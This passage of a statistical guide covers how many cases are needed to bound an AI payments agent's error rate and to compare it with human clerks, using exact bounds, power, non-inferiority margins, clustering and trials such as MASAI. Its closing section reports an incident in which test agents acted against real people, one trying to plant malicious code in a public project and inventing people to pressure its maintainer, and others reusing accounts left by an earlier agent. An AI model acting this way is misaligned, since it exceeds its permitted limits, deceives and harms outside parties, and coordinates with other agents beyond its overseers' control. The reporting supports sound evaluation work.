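| 628 | 2 | 16 weeks | 97% | 87% | 39% | 5% |
| 773 | 3 | 19 weeks | 99% | 93% | 46% | 5% |

An agent with a true error rate of 0.2% would make about four wrong high-risk payments a year, a fifth of what the owner tolerates. The zero-error plan is the shortest and cheapest to run, but it would refuse this agent 45% of the time. It may also be hard to enforce, because an owner who believes the agent is good and knows that good agents often fail this test has an excuse to ignore a failure.

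*AgentAssay* (2026), a method for testing agents whose behaviour varies from run to run, shows how such a plan controls false passes. The method passes an agent only if the lower end of the interval for its success rate is above the required rate. The paper proves that, with an exact interval, the chance of passing an agent below that rate cannot exceed the chosen limit. This guarantee does not limit how often a good agent fails the test, so the owner has to control false refusals separately.

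To do that, the owner must name a second error rate, one low enough that refusing the agent would be a clear mistake. Suppose the owner picks 0.2% and accepts a false refusal chance of at most 20%. The procedure has three steps:

1. Start with no errors allowed and find the smallest number of payments that keeps the false pass chance at 1% to 5% or less.
2. Calculate how often an agent with a 0.2% error rate would fail that plan.
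3. If the answer is more than 20%, allow one more error and repeat both calculations.

The chance of wrongly refusing the agent is 45% if the trial allows no errors, 24% if it allows one and 13% if it allows two. The owner should therefore plan for 628 payments and pass the agent if it makes no more than two errors. To bring that chance below 10%, the owner would need a trial of 773 payments that allows up to three errors.

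The number of payments needed rises sharply if a good agent's error rate is close to the tolerable rate. To give an agent with a 0.5% error rate an 80% chance of passing, the owner would need about 1,940 high-risk payments, almost a year's worth, and could allow up to 12 errors. A company that expects its agent to err at about half the tolerable rate should know this before committing to a two-month trial.

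The owner also has to keep to the chosen plan. Extending the test from 299 payments to 473 after an error would raise the chance of a false pass from 5% to 7.6%, an example of the wider problem with checking results repeatedly.

### Why the normal approximation fails

The more familiar formula for these bounds can be unreliable when there are few errors. It takes the observed error rate, *p̂*, and adds and subtracts a multiple of its standard error, √(*p̂*(1 − *p̂*)/*n*). The formula relies on the central limit theorem, according to which the average of many independent results approximately follows a normal distribution, the symmetrical bell curve. With few errors, the distribution of the count is far from symmetrical, because the count cannot fall below zero.

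The failure is most obvious when a trial finds no errors. Both *p̂* and the standard error are then zero, so the formula gives an upper bound of 0% whether the trial covered ten payments or ten thousand. *Safety evaluation and confidence intervals* (1997), an article for emergency physicians, warned that the usual approximate methods cannot be applied when a study finds no adverse events.

The normal approximation can also mislead when the agent has made an error, and the owner may not notice in that case. For one error in 299 payments, the approximation gives a one-sided upper bound of 0.88%, which is under the ceiling, while the exact bound is 1.6%. An owner who used the approximation would pass any agent with no more than one error in 299 payments. An agent with a true error rate of 1% would then have a 20% chance of passing, four times the intended risk.

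Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested the normal approximation on simulated evaluations of language models. They drew true accuracy rates at random between 0% and 100%, simulated tests of 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions, and counted how often each type of interval contained the true rate. With 100 questions, the normal approximation's 95% intervals contained it only 92.5% of the time, and smaller tests did worse. *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals* (2012) reports that for samples of 20 the intervals contained the true rate 85.1% of the time on average, and close to 0% of the time when the outcome was very rare or very common.

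The shortfall from 95% to 92.5% is an average over all accuracy rates, most of them far from the extremes, so it understates the problem for an agent that rarely makes errors. For an agent with a true error rate of 1%, a 95% interval calculated this way from 100 cases would contain the true rate only about 63% of the time. In 37% of such trials the agent makes no errors, so the interval shrinks to a single point at zero.

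Bowyer and colleagues recommend two replacements, the Wilson interval and a Bayesian interval. The Wilson interval still uses a normal approximation, but it calculates the standard error from each candidate rate instead of the observed one, so it keeps some width even when the test finds no errors. A Bayesian interval starts from a prior, a statement of how plausible each error rate was before the test, and updates it with the results. Bowyer and colleagues consider the Clopper-Pearson interval too wide in practice, because it contains the true rate more often than its stated confidence level requires. *Exact confidence intervals and hypothesis tests for parameters of discrete distributions* (2014) explains that some mismatch is unavoidable because errors come in whole numbers. Without added randomness, no interval can have exactly 95% coverage for every possible true rate.

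Their advice suits a researcher who wants to describe a model's accuracy, but an owner who sets a pass mark needs to keep the chance of a false pass within 5%. The one-sided Wilson bound would fall below 1% after only 268 clean payments, and an agent with a 1% error rate has a 6.8% chance of getting that far without an error. The exact bound always keeps the chance of a false pass within the limit. According to *The cost of using exact confidence intervals for a binomial proportion* (2013), some regulators require exact intervals for this reason. The extra width that Bowyer and colleagues object to is negligible here because the owner chooses the number of payments, and 299 payments bring the chance of a false pass to 4.95%, just under the limit.

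The Bayesian bound gives nearly the same answer if the owner treats every error rate from 0% to 100% as equally plausible beforehand. Each plan then needs exactly one payment fewer, so a clean trial would need 298. Other priors can change the requirement much more, so the owner needs good grounds for choosing one.

For the payments trial, the owner should use the one-sided exact bound to decide whether the agent passes. A Wilson or Bayesian interval is reasonable for reporting the estimated error rate. The normal approximation is unsuitable for either purpose when errors are this rare.

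### What the bound does not mean

After 299 clean payments, the upper bound on the error rate is 1%, which is different from the chance that the next payment is wrong. *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* illustrates the difference with its record of ten clean cases. The upper bound is 25.9%, but if every error rate was equally plausible beforehand, the eleventh case has a 1 in 12 chance of failing, or 8.3%. On the same assumption, the next payment after 299 clean ones has a 1 in 301 chance of being wrong.

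The 95% describes how the test performs over many trials, not necessarily the probability that an agent that passes has a true error rate below 1%. Suppose a company tests 100 agents, of which 90 have an error rate of exactly 1% and ten have a rate of 0.2%. Under the zero-error plan, between four and five of the worse agents and between five and six of the better ones would pass on average. Nearly half the agents that passed would be at the tolerable limit, even though the test worked as designed. How far the owner can trust a pass therefore depends partly on prior evidence of how good such agents usually are.

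The 5% risk also applies to each trial separately. If a company ran a trial for each of 100 types of action, and the agent's error rate was at the limit in all of them, the company would wrongly clear about five types on average and almost certainly at least one. To keep the risk of wrongly clearing any type at 5%, it would need a higher confidence level in each trial.

An agent that makes no errors in the trial may still make some later. An agent with a true error rate of 0.2% has a better than even chance of passing the zero-error plan and a 98% chance of making at least one wrong high-risk payment in the following year. Such an error would not mean that the trial had failed.

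*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that using an upper 95% bound to be cautious may backfire in a later prediction or decision. After 299 clean payments, the owner might treat the 1% bound as the expected error rate and forecast losses of $416,000 a year. If the true rate is 0.2%, the expected loss is about $83,000. The higher figure is useful for checking whether the company could survive a bad case, but budgeting with it could lead the company to spend far more on supervision than supervision saves.

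A bound on single cases does not settle the risk over a series of attempts, which also depends on whether the agent keeps its progress after a failure. In *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) studied tests of whether an agent could complete a dangerous task with several steps, such as setting up its own infrastructure. Suppose evaluators start an agent at each of four steps ten times, and it fails every time. If any later failure would send the agent back to the beginning, this record supports the claim, at 97.5% confidence, that the agent has at most a 1% chance of finishing within 169 attempts at individual steps. If the agent would keep its progress after each failure, the record supports that claim for only ten attempts. The payments agent could face a similar problem if a fraudster submits a forged invoice, learns why the agent rejected it,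 and tries again with a better one.

The bound applies only to cases like those in the trial. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (Wiesbrock, 2026) gives the example of software that recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. Its measured accuracy is 94% on 900 pictures of cats and 100 of dogs, but 86% if those numbers are reversed. Both tests are done correctly on 1,000 pictures, but neither result matches the 90.7% that the software would achieve with the mix of cats and dogs in Germany.

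The mix of payments matters in the same way. Suppose the agent errs on 4% of payments to suppliers whose bank details have recently changed and 0.5% of other high-risk payments. If payments to those suppliers make up 5% of the trial, the overall error rate is about 0.7%. If they later make up 25% of the work, it rises to about 1.4%, although the agent is no worse at either kind of payment. A larger trial with the original mix would only measure the 0.7% more precisely.

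The confidence level covers only what the owner has measured, not what the owner assumes. *READY or Not* (2026) uses a one-sided exact bound to decide whether business agents are ready for deployment. In one analysis of 375 test cases, it combines the measured success rate on cases the agent handled alone with an assumed success rate for cases sent to people, and applies the bound only to the measured part. If the payments agent passes ten difficult payments a week to clerks, its clean record on the other 30 is no evidence that the clerks handle those ten correctly.

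## How many cases it takes to compare an agent with people

An owner who compares the agent's error rate with the clerks' rate, instead of with a fixed 1% ceiling, has to estimate two rates and usually needs a trial with many more payments.

### The formula for two groups

Suppose the company assigns each high-risk payment at random to the agent, working alone, or to a clerk. An auditor who does not know which of them prepared a payment scores it before any money leaves. To detect a difference between the two true error rates, the number of payments each group needs is about

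*n* = (*a* + *b*)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)².

*p*₁ is the clerks' true error rate and *p*₂ is the agent's. The constant *a* sets the risk of finding a difference where none exists. For a 5% risk, *a* is 1.645 in a one-sided test, which checks only whether the agent is worse, and 1.960 in a two-sided test, which checks for a difference in either direction. The constant *b* sets the power and is 0.842 for 80% or 1.282 for 90%. Each term *p*(1 − *p*) is the variance of a single payment's result, which measures how much that result can vary by chance.

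If the clerks err in 1% of payments and the agent in 2%, the variances are 0.0099 and 0.0196, and the squared difference between the error rates is 0.0001. A one-sided test with 80% power then requires about 1,825 payments in each group.

An owner who already knows how many payments are available can turn the formula round and solve it for the MDE:

MDE = *p*₂ − *p*₁ = (*a* + *b*) × √([*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / *n*).

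The agent's rate appears on both sides of the equation, so the owner starts with a guess and repeats the calculation until the answer settles. With 1,000 payments per group and clerks at 1%, guessing that the agent also errs at 1% gives an MDE of 1.11 points, which puts the agent's rate at 2.11%. Using that rate gives 1.37 points, and further rounds give 1.43 and finally 1.44. A trial with 2,000 payments in total therefore has an 80% chance of detecting a worse agent only if the agent errs in about 2.4% of payments, nearly two and a half times the clerks' rate.

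The version of this formula in J-PAL's guide assumes that results vary equally in both groups. This is a poor assumption for rare errors, because doubling the error rate almost doubles the variance. With the same constants, J-PAL's version would give the first answer, 1.11 points, and make the trial look more sensitive than it is.

| Agent's true error rate (clerks at 1%) | Payments needed in each group | Time at 20 payments a week in each group |
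|---|---|---|
| 5% | 222 | 11 weeks |
| 3% | 603 | 30 weeks |
| 2.44% | 1,000 | 50 weeks |
| 2% | about 1,825 | 91 weeks |
| 1.5% | about 6,100 | almost 6 years |

Showing that an agent is better than people also takes many cases when people rarely make mistakes. To detect a fall in the error rate from 1% to 0.5% with a two-sided test, the owner would need about 4,670 payments in each group. Kaur's figure of 3,679 prompts per model for the same fall corresponds to a one-sided test.

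The company could shorten the trial by having the agent and a clerk prepare the same payments without seeing each other's work. Each payment then counts in both groups, so about 1,825 payments would be enough to distinguish a 2% error rate from a 1% rate, or fewer if the same difficult payments tend to cause errors by both. Audited records of the clerks' past work could also help if the payments were similar and the auditors equally careful. Even with unlimited records, though, the agent would still have to prepare about 1,210 payments.

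The formula relies on the normal approximation, which is good enough for planning when the formula implies a few dozen errors in total. Fisher's exact test is safer for the final analysis because it directly calculates how likely each split of the errors between the two groups would be if both had the same error rate. It is also somewhat stricter, so the number of payments needed would rise from 1,825 to roughly 2,000.

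### When a trial finds no significant difference

Suppose the owner runs a smaller trial, with 300 payments in each group, and the true error rate is 2% for the agent and 1% for the clerks. The trial has about a 74% chance of finding no significant difference. That chance would be higher with fewer payments, so if the owner treats "no significant difference" as a pass, collecting less evidence makes the agent more likely to pass.

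Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran a careful trial that illustrates the problem, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They tested whether language models help people with little laboratory experience do work that could be misused. They randomly gave 153 people either the internet alone or the internet plus the leading models of mid-2025, and had them work without guidance over 39 four-hour sessions. The main outcome was completing three tasks that together model the production of a virus. A higher success rate in the AI group would be the bad result, because the worry is that AI makes such work easier.

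Four of the 77 people with the models completed all three tasks (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without them (6.6%). The ratio of the two success rates was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data were compatible with anything from the models cutting the success rate by about three-quarters to multiplying it by 2.6. The difference was not significant, but the trial did not show that the models gave novices no help. Hong and colleagues caution that the low success rates limit what can be concluded from the main result.

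The trial was too small because its planners expected far more successes. They assumed that 18.8% of people would succeed without the models and 40.4% with them, a difference that about 75 people per group would give 90% power to detect. Only 6.6% succeeded without the models, and at that rate the formula above gives an MDE of about 13 points at 80% power. The models would have had to triple the success rate, to about 20%, for the trial to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect. Detecting a doubling would have taken about 250 people per group.

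The researchers also looked at outcomes that occurred more often. They divided the tasks into 22 steps, and the AI group had the higher completion rate on 21 of them. This is some evidence that the models helped, but it is weaker than 21 independent results would be, because people who finish one step are more likely to finish the next. An analysis done after the trial, using a statistical model that pooled all the tasks, estimated that AI help multiplied success on a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The upper end happens to match that of the main result, but this interval is for a typical task and depends on the model's assumptions. For the original three-task outcome, the same model gave a ratio of 1.32, while the raw counts gave 0.79. There were only nine successes in total, so whether AI seemed to help or hinder depended on the method of analysis.

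### Power calculated after the result

After the trial, Hong and colleagues calculated that it had 36% power to detect a doubling of the odds of success and 73% power to detect a tripling. From a base rate of 6.6%, those changes would raise the success rate to about 12% and 17%. The calculation is useful because it takes only the base rate from the data, and the researchers chose the effect sizes without reference to the difference they had found.

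Another common practice is to calculate power from the observed difference. Hoenig and Heisey (2001), in *The Abuse of Power*, explained that this adds nothing because the p-value already determines the result. The p-value is the chance of a difference at least as large as the observed one if the true rates are equal. In a one-sided test at 5%, a p-value of 0.05 always gives an "observed power" of 50%, a p-value of 0.20 gives 21%, and a p-value of 0.40 gives 8%. Every non-significant result therefore appears to come from a trial with less than 50% power, however many cases the trial had.

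High observed power does not make a non-significant result stronger evidence that an agent is safe. Suppose that two trials find the agent worse than the clerks, with p-values of 0.06 and 0.40. The first trial is stronger evidence that the agent is worse, but it also has higher observed power, so a reader who relied on observed power would take it as stronger evidence that the agent is no worse. A confidence interval for the difference avoids this mistake because it gives the range of differences that the trial has not ruled out.

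### Exaggerated differences in small trials

Small trials can also exaggerate the differences they do find significant. Suppose that the clerks err in 1% of payments, the agent errs in 1.5%, and the trial has 1,000 payments in each group. The trial has about a 26% chance of finding the agent significantly worse. The observed gap must be at least about 0.8 points to reach significance, although the true gap is only 0.5. Among trials that reach significance, the observed gap would average 1.1 points, more than twice the true one.

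Gelman and Carlin (2014), in *Beyond Power Calculations*, describe a type M error, for magnitude, in which a significant result exaggerates the difference, and a type S error, for sign, in which it points the wrong way. If the agent erred in 0.9% of payments and the clerks in 1%, a two-sided test with 1,000 payments each would rarely be significant, but about a quarter of the significant results would show the agent as worse. More cases reduce both problems. In a trial with 80% power to detect an error rate of 2% against 1%, significant results would exaggerate the gap by only about 14% on average.

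The exaggeration can carry over into the next trial, because researchers often take their expected effect from published work. J-PAL warns that published studies usually give an optimistic estimate of the effect to expect. If the owner planned a trial around a reported gap of 1.1 points when the true gap was 0.5, the new trial would have far too few payments.

An agent's score can also vary between runs on identical tasks. For *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran coding agents ten times each on the same 500 software problems, a total of 60,000 attempts. The gap between an agent's best and worst run ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, depending on the agent and its settings. One agent solved 21.4% of the problems in its worst run and 26.4% in its best. A supplier could run its agent several times, publish the best score and appear to outperform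 a rival or people without changing the agent. Bjarnason and colleagues recommend running each task several times and using a power analysis to decide how many runs are needed.

### Testing whether the agent is no worse

In a non-inferiority trial, the owner assumes that the agent is worse than the clerks by at least a stated margin, and passes the agent only if the data rule this out. To check, the owner calculates an upper confidence bound for the difference in error rates and sees whether it is below the margin. If the agent and the clerks each handle 50 payments without an error, an ordinary comparison finds no difference, but the agent fails a non-inferiority test with a one-point margin because its true error rate could still be almost six percentage points above the clerks'.

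The sample-size formula changes only in its last term. If *m* is the margin, then

*n* = (*a* + *b*)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*m* − (*p*₂ − *p*₁))².

With a one-percentage-point margin and true error rates of 1% in both groups, a one-sided test at the 5% level with 80% power needs about 1,225 payments per group. If the agent errs in only 0.5% of payments, about 410 are enough. If it errs in 1.2%, the test needs about 2,100, although the agent is still well within the margin. When both rates are 1%, halving the margin quadruples the number to about 4,900.

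A "non-inferior" agent can still be worse than people, as long as the difference is smaller than the margin. If the clerks erred in 1% of payments and the agent in 1.5%, a trial with 20,000 payments in each group would probably show both that the agent was significantly worse and that it was non-inferior with a margin of one percentage point.

The margin therefore determines how much extra harm the company accepts. If the clerks erred in 1% of payments, a one-point margin could admit an agent with an error rate of almost 2%, nearly twice the owner's limit. At $20,000 per wrong payment, that could increase annual losses by up to about $416,000. If the clerks erred in 0.5% of payments, a half-point margin would keep the agent within the 1% limit. The trial would then take about 2,460 payments in each group if the agent was as good as the clerks, or 4,920 in total, which is more than two years'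 supply. Testing the same agent against the fixed 1% limit would take about 1,940 payments.

Carelessly mixing the two groups makes a difference harder to find in a trial that looks for one. J-PAL calculates that such a trial needs four times as many people if only half of the treatment group receives the treatment and nobody in the comparison group does. In a non-inferiority trial, the same mixing helps a bad agent pass. Suppose the agent errs in 2% of payments and clerks err in 1%, but clerks quietly handle half of the payments assigned to the agent. The agent's group would then show an error rate of about 1.5%. With a margin of one percentage point and 1,225 payments per group, the agent's chance of wrongly passing would rise from 5% to about 30%.

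Errors that auditors miss have a similar effect. If auditors caught only half of the errors in both groups, a true one-point gap would look like half a point, and the chance of a false pass would be about 42%. Setting the margin as a ratio of the two error rates avoids this bias, because missing half the errors in both groups leaves the ratio unchanged.

### The MASAI trial

The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI), a large Swedish study, used a ratio of this kind to judge AI in breast cancer screening. Two radiologists normally read each mammogram in the Swedish screening programme. The trial randomly assigned women to that standard or to a procedure in which an AI system scored the cancer risk of each examination from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the examinations that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The radiologists could see the score and,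 for scores of 8 or more, marks on suspicious areas. A radiologist always made the final decision, so the trial did not test AI reading alone.

The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which are breast cancers not detected at screening but diagnosed before the next screening round, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening. In *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, Lång, Josefsson and colleagues set the non-inferiority margin at 20% more interval cancers than under standard reading, after weighing the harm of additional cancers against radiologists' workload. They planned to follow 100,000 women for at least two years and expected that number to give at least 80% power. After testing whether AI-supported reading was no worse than standard reading, they planned to test a secondary hypothesis that it was better.

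The researchers published the margin before follow-up ended, so they could not have chosen it to fit the final result. The trial's public registration, *Mammography Screening With Artificial Intelligence (MASAI)* (2021), had appeared on 9 April 2021, three days before enrolment began.

Interval cancers take time to appear, so the researchers used the cancer detection rate for an early safety check. After about 80,000 women had enrolled, they could have stopped the trial if AI-supported reading had detected no more than 3 cancers per 1,000 women. It detected 6.1 per 1,000, compared with 5.1 under standard reading, and reduced the number of readings by 44.3%. This was good reason to continue, but it did not show whether more cancers would appear later among women screened with AI-supported reading.

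Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) reported the trial's final results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. The trial randomised 105,934 women and excluded 19 from the analysis, leaving 53,043 in the AI group and 52,872 in the standard group, according to The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*.

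| | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| 95% confidence interval | 1.23 to 1.92 | 1.42 to 2.15 |
| Sensitivity (share of cancers that screening found) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of women without cancer whom screening cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The ratio of the interval cancer rates was 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The upper end was below the non-inferiority margin of 1.20, so AI-supported reading was non-inferior. The interval also included 1, so the trial did not show that AI-supported reading led to fewer interval cancers. The p-value of 0.41 tests for a difference between the two rates and does not weaken the non-inferiority result. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* nevertheless says that AI reduces later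 diagnoses by 12%. An expert panel's position paper, *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, more accurately calls that reduction nonsignificant.

The procedure passed narrowly. The published rates imply 82 interval cancers in the AI group and 93 in the standard group, and a standard approximation reproduces the reported interval from these counts. By the same approximation, 84 interval cancers in the AI group would have raised the upper end to 1.21. The procedure would then have failed, although two more cancers among some 53,000 women would hardly have changed the evidence.

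The trial was also less certain to succeed than its planned 80% power suggests. At the interval cancer rate in the standard group, a trial of this size has 80% power only if AI-supported reading truly reduces interval cancers by about 23%. If the two procedures were equally good, the trial would have had about a 24% chance of passing, and it would have needed more than half a million women to raise that chance to 80%.

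The evidence that AI-supported reading finds more cancers at screening is stronger. The difference in sensitivity was statistically significant, and Gommers and colleagues found it for invasive cancers but not for cancers still confined to where they began. Much of the gain came from cancers detected at screening, which rose from 5.0 to 6.4 per 1,000 women according to the expert panel. Some of those cancers might never have harmed the women who had them, so higher detection alone does not show a benefit. Lång and colleagues consider the interval cancer rate an important indicator of how well screening works because interval cancers generally have a worse prognosis than those found at screening.

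The payments company could not practically use a margin as tight as MASAI's. Its clerks have an error rate of 1%, so allowing 20% more errors would set the margin at 0.2 percentage points. If the agent were exactly as good as the clerks, the trial would need about 30,600 payments in each group, or more than 29 years of the company's high-risk work.

A tighter margin can be practical when the outcome is common and both methods judge the same cases. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, a study known as GEMINI, compared the number of confirmed cancers that AI-supported and standard reading detected, with a margin of 10%. Its planners calculated that 65 confirmed cancers would give 91.5% power, partly because they expected the two methods to agree on 95% of them. Finding 65 cancers would still require screening about 13,000 women at the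 detection rate for standard reading in MASAI. The owner could run a similar comparison by giving the agent and the clerks the same forged invoices and counting how many each rejects. This would show which is better at recognising forgeries, but not how often either makes a mistake on a genuine invoice.

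## Getting enough high-risk cases, and independent ones

If auditors check 1,000 payments drawn at random from the agent's ordinary work, about 50 will be high-risk. If they find no errors, the upper bound on the overall error rate is 0.3%, but the bound for high-risk payments is 5.8% because it rests on only those 50 cases. The 950 routine payments would lower that bound only if the agent erred equally often on both kinds, and the owner has no grounds for assuming that. The auditors would have to check almost 6,000 randomly drawn payments to collect 299 high-risk ones.

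### Sampling by risk

Stratified sampling avoids this waste by dividing the payments into groups, called strata, and drawing a set number from each. The auditors could check all 40 high-risk payments each week and 40 of the 760 routine ones. After seven and a half weeks they would have checked 600 payments, 300 of them high-risk. A random sample of the same size would contain about 30. Stratification saves the auditors' time but does not shorten the trial, because the agent still receives only 40 high-risk payments a week.

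The owner can also oversample, which means taking more of one kind of case than its share of the work. Suppose 10% of high-risk payments go to suppliers whose bank details have recently changed, and the owner worries about these most. From past records, the owner takes 200 such payments and 200 other high-risk payments and has the agent process them all. The agent makes eight errors in the first group (4%) and one in the second (0.5%).

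Pooling the two groups gives nine errors in 400 payments, or 2.25%. That is too high, because half the sample came from a group that makes up a tenth of the work. Reweighting corrects this by multiplying each group's error rate by its real share:

0.10 × 4% + 0.90 × 0.5% = 0.85%.

Wiesbrock recommends the same correction for the software that tells cats from dogs. The weighted rate is right only while the 10% share holds and the sampled payments are typical of their group. For example, changed-details payments drawn only from cases a clerk had flagged would probably be harder than the rest of that group.

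An estimate of 0.85% also doesn't prove that the rate is below 1%. To bound a weighted rate cautiously, the owner can bound each group at 97.5% confidence, so that both bounds hold together at least 95% of the time, and then weight the bounds. Here the bounds are 7.7% and 2.75%, which give a weighted bound of about 3.25%. Most of that comes from the second group, where only 200 payments represent 90% of the work. The combined rate would have been most precise if the owner had drawn only about 95 of the 400 payments from the changed-details group. Oversampling a dangerous group is therefore most useful when that group has its own ceiling.

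### Past cases and constructed cases

Replaying past payments is the quickest way to get more high-risk cases. The company gives the agent the documents for settled payments and compares the agent's decisions with the right ones. A year's records contain about 2,080 high-risk payments, so the agent could process 299 in a day or two without putting any money at risk.

A replay is good evidence only if future payments resemble past ones, and fraudsters change their methods. The files must contain only what was known when each payment was due, because a later note that the supplier's account was fraudulent would give the agent the answer. Any past mistakes the company never noticed will be marked correct in the records, so an agent that repeats them will score well. Replay also cannot test how the agent behaves when it has to phone a supplier and wait for a reply. If developers used the same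 payments to improve the agent, it will probably do better on them than on new work.

Testers can also construct cases for the trial, such as forged invoices. They can make as many as they need and include frauds that the company has never met. But constructed cases do not show how often such frauds occur. Suppose the agent pays six of 300 forged invoices, or 2%. With that same test result, it will pay about one real forgery every 12 years if one high-risk payment in 500 is forged, but about two a year if one in 20 is.

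Software testers often construct cases by systematically combining features such as currency, invoice type and payment size, which covers many combinations with few tests. Wiesbrock argues that the results are not valid for an AI system unless testers know how often each combination occurs in use, because otherwise nothing connects the results to the work the system will do. The payments owner could use constructed cases to reject a bad agent early and live payments to decide whether an agent passes.

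### Separate ceilings for several risk classes

An error can do much more harm in some high-risk payments than in others, so the owner may want a separate ceiling for each class. The three ceilings in the table average exactly 1% when weighted by the number of payments. The last column shows what the owner would need to keep the chance of at least one false pass across the three classes at 5%.

| Class | Payments a week | Ceiling | Clean payments needed | Needed with 5% risk across all classes |
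|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very large transfers | 4 | 0.25% | 1,197 (almost 6 years) | 1,636 (almost 8 years) |
| First payments to new suppliers | 12 | 0.75% | 398 (33 weeks) | 544 (45 weeks) |
| Other high-risk payments | 24 | 1.25% | 239 (10 weeks) | 326 (14 weeks) |

Suppose the agent's true error rate is at the ceiling in all three classes. Each class then has a 5% chance of a false pass, and the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95³, or 14%. With five classes it would be 23%. To bring the total back to 5%, the owner can divide 5% by the number of classes and allow each of the three a 1.67% chance of a false pass. This method, the Bonferroni correction, keeps the total at or below 5% even if the results for different classes are related.

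The correction is necessary if the agent can gain autonomy in one class while failing in another. If the owner will widen autonomy only when the agent passes every class, no correction is needed, because an agent at the ceiling in any class already has at most a 5% chance of passing that class. This stricter rule also makes good agents more likely to fail. An agent with an 80% chance of passing each of three classes has only a 51% chance of passing all three.

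The class with the fewest payments has the lowest ceiling, so it takes by far the longest to test. Combining it with the other classes would shorten the trial, but an excellent record on first payments to new suppliers could then hide a poor one on very large transfers.

### When one error makes another more likely

All these numbers depend on the agent's errors being independent. Errors on payments to the same supplier often aren't, because the payments share an invoice layout, a currency and a contact person. An agent that misreads one of the supplier's invoices may misread them all. Errors can also be related across suppliers, because the agent uses one model for every payment and may repeat a mistake.

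The intracluster correlation, *r*, measures how similar results are within a group. It is 0 when payments to the same supplier are no more alike than payments to different suppliers, and 1 when payments to the same supplier always have the same result. If an agent has a 1% error rate and *r* is 0.1, then after one wrong payment to a supplier, another payment to that supplier has about an 11% chance of being wrong.

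To see how this affects a trial, let *v* be the variance of a single payment's result. If *m* payments to one supplier are independent, the variance of their error count is *mv*. If they are correlated, each of the *m*(*m* − 1) ordered pairs of payments adds a further *rv*, so the total is *mv* × [1 + (*m* − 1)*r*]. The factor in brackets is the design effect, by which correlation multiplies the variance:

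design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1)*r*.

With 20 payments per supplier and a correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.1 = 2.9. The owner therefore needs about 299 × 2.9 = 867 payments to get as much information as from 299 independent ones. At 40 a week, that takes about 22 weeks instead of seven and a half.

Dividing 299 correlated payments by 2.9 gives an effective sample size of about 103, the number of independent payments that would be equally informative. If all 299 were clean, the upper bound on the error rate would be about 2.9%, rather than the 1% it would be if the payments were independent.

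| Payments per supplier | Design effect at *r* = 0.1 | Payments needed | Suppliers needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 299 | 299 |
| 5 | 1.4 | 419 | 84 |
| 20 | 2.9 | 867 | 44 |
| 100 | 10.9 | 3,259 | 33 |

Sampling more suppliers is much more efficient than sampling more payments to the same suppliers. At a correlation of 0.1, no supplier can contribute more information than ten independent payments, however many invoices it sends. The auditors could cap the sample at five payments per supplier, but they would then have to reweight the results, because large suppliers would make up less of the sample than of the real work.

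The owner will rarely know *r* in advance, and the number of payments needed depends heavily on it. With 20 payments per supplier, the trial needs about 583 payments if *r* is 0.05 and about 1,435 if it is 0.2. A trial with no errors can't show how errors cluster, so the owner could instead estimate the correlation from near misses or disagreements with reviewers. These are more frequent, although they may cluster differently.

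The design effect describes how widely an error count varies, so it gives only an approximate chance of seeing no errors. In the beta-binomial, a standard model, each supplier has its own error rate. Under that model, the example with 20 payments per supplier needs about 560 clean payments from 28 suppliers. The figure of 867 is more cautious, which is sensible when the pattern of errors is unknown.

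Grouping by supplier can also miss the real cause of an error. If half the suppliers use the same accounting software and the agent misreads one of its invoice formats, including more suppliers that use it adds little independent evidence. The owner should look for anything that many payments share, including invoice formats, templates and the tools the agent uses.

### Two incidents in 2026

Two incidents in July 2026 showed the effect of shared causes. In the first, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, found that agents in one of its tests had acted against real people and organisations. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, it had run a hacking challenge 122 times with seven models and found 19 actions outside the limits of the test, spread across 10 of the runs. In the most serious, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public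 software project and invented several people to press the project's maintainer to approve it.

Agents took at least one such action in ten of the 122 runs (8%). Dividing the 19 actions by 122 would give a failure rate of 16%, but this counts several actions by the same agent as separate failures. The rate also varied widely between models. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, in nine of its 43 runs (21%). OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs (3%). The five other models took none in their 44 runs.

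The nine Mythos 5 runs were not independent either. One agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, along with instructions for reusing its accounts. Later agents found and used what it had left. AISI says the 19 cases were not separate incidents and most arose from a single line of activity by one agent. An exact confidence bound calculated from 9 in 43 would therefore be more precise than the data support.

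The 21% figure also can't be applied to ordinary use, because AISI had given the agents open internet access and switched off the developers' filters against misuse. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to believe that it could not solve the challenge within the rules. AISI does not yet know how likely the behaviour is in other settings, or when the agents understood that their actions were real. A single case was enough to show that the behaviour was possible, but estimating its frequency would require many independent runs under realistic conditions.

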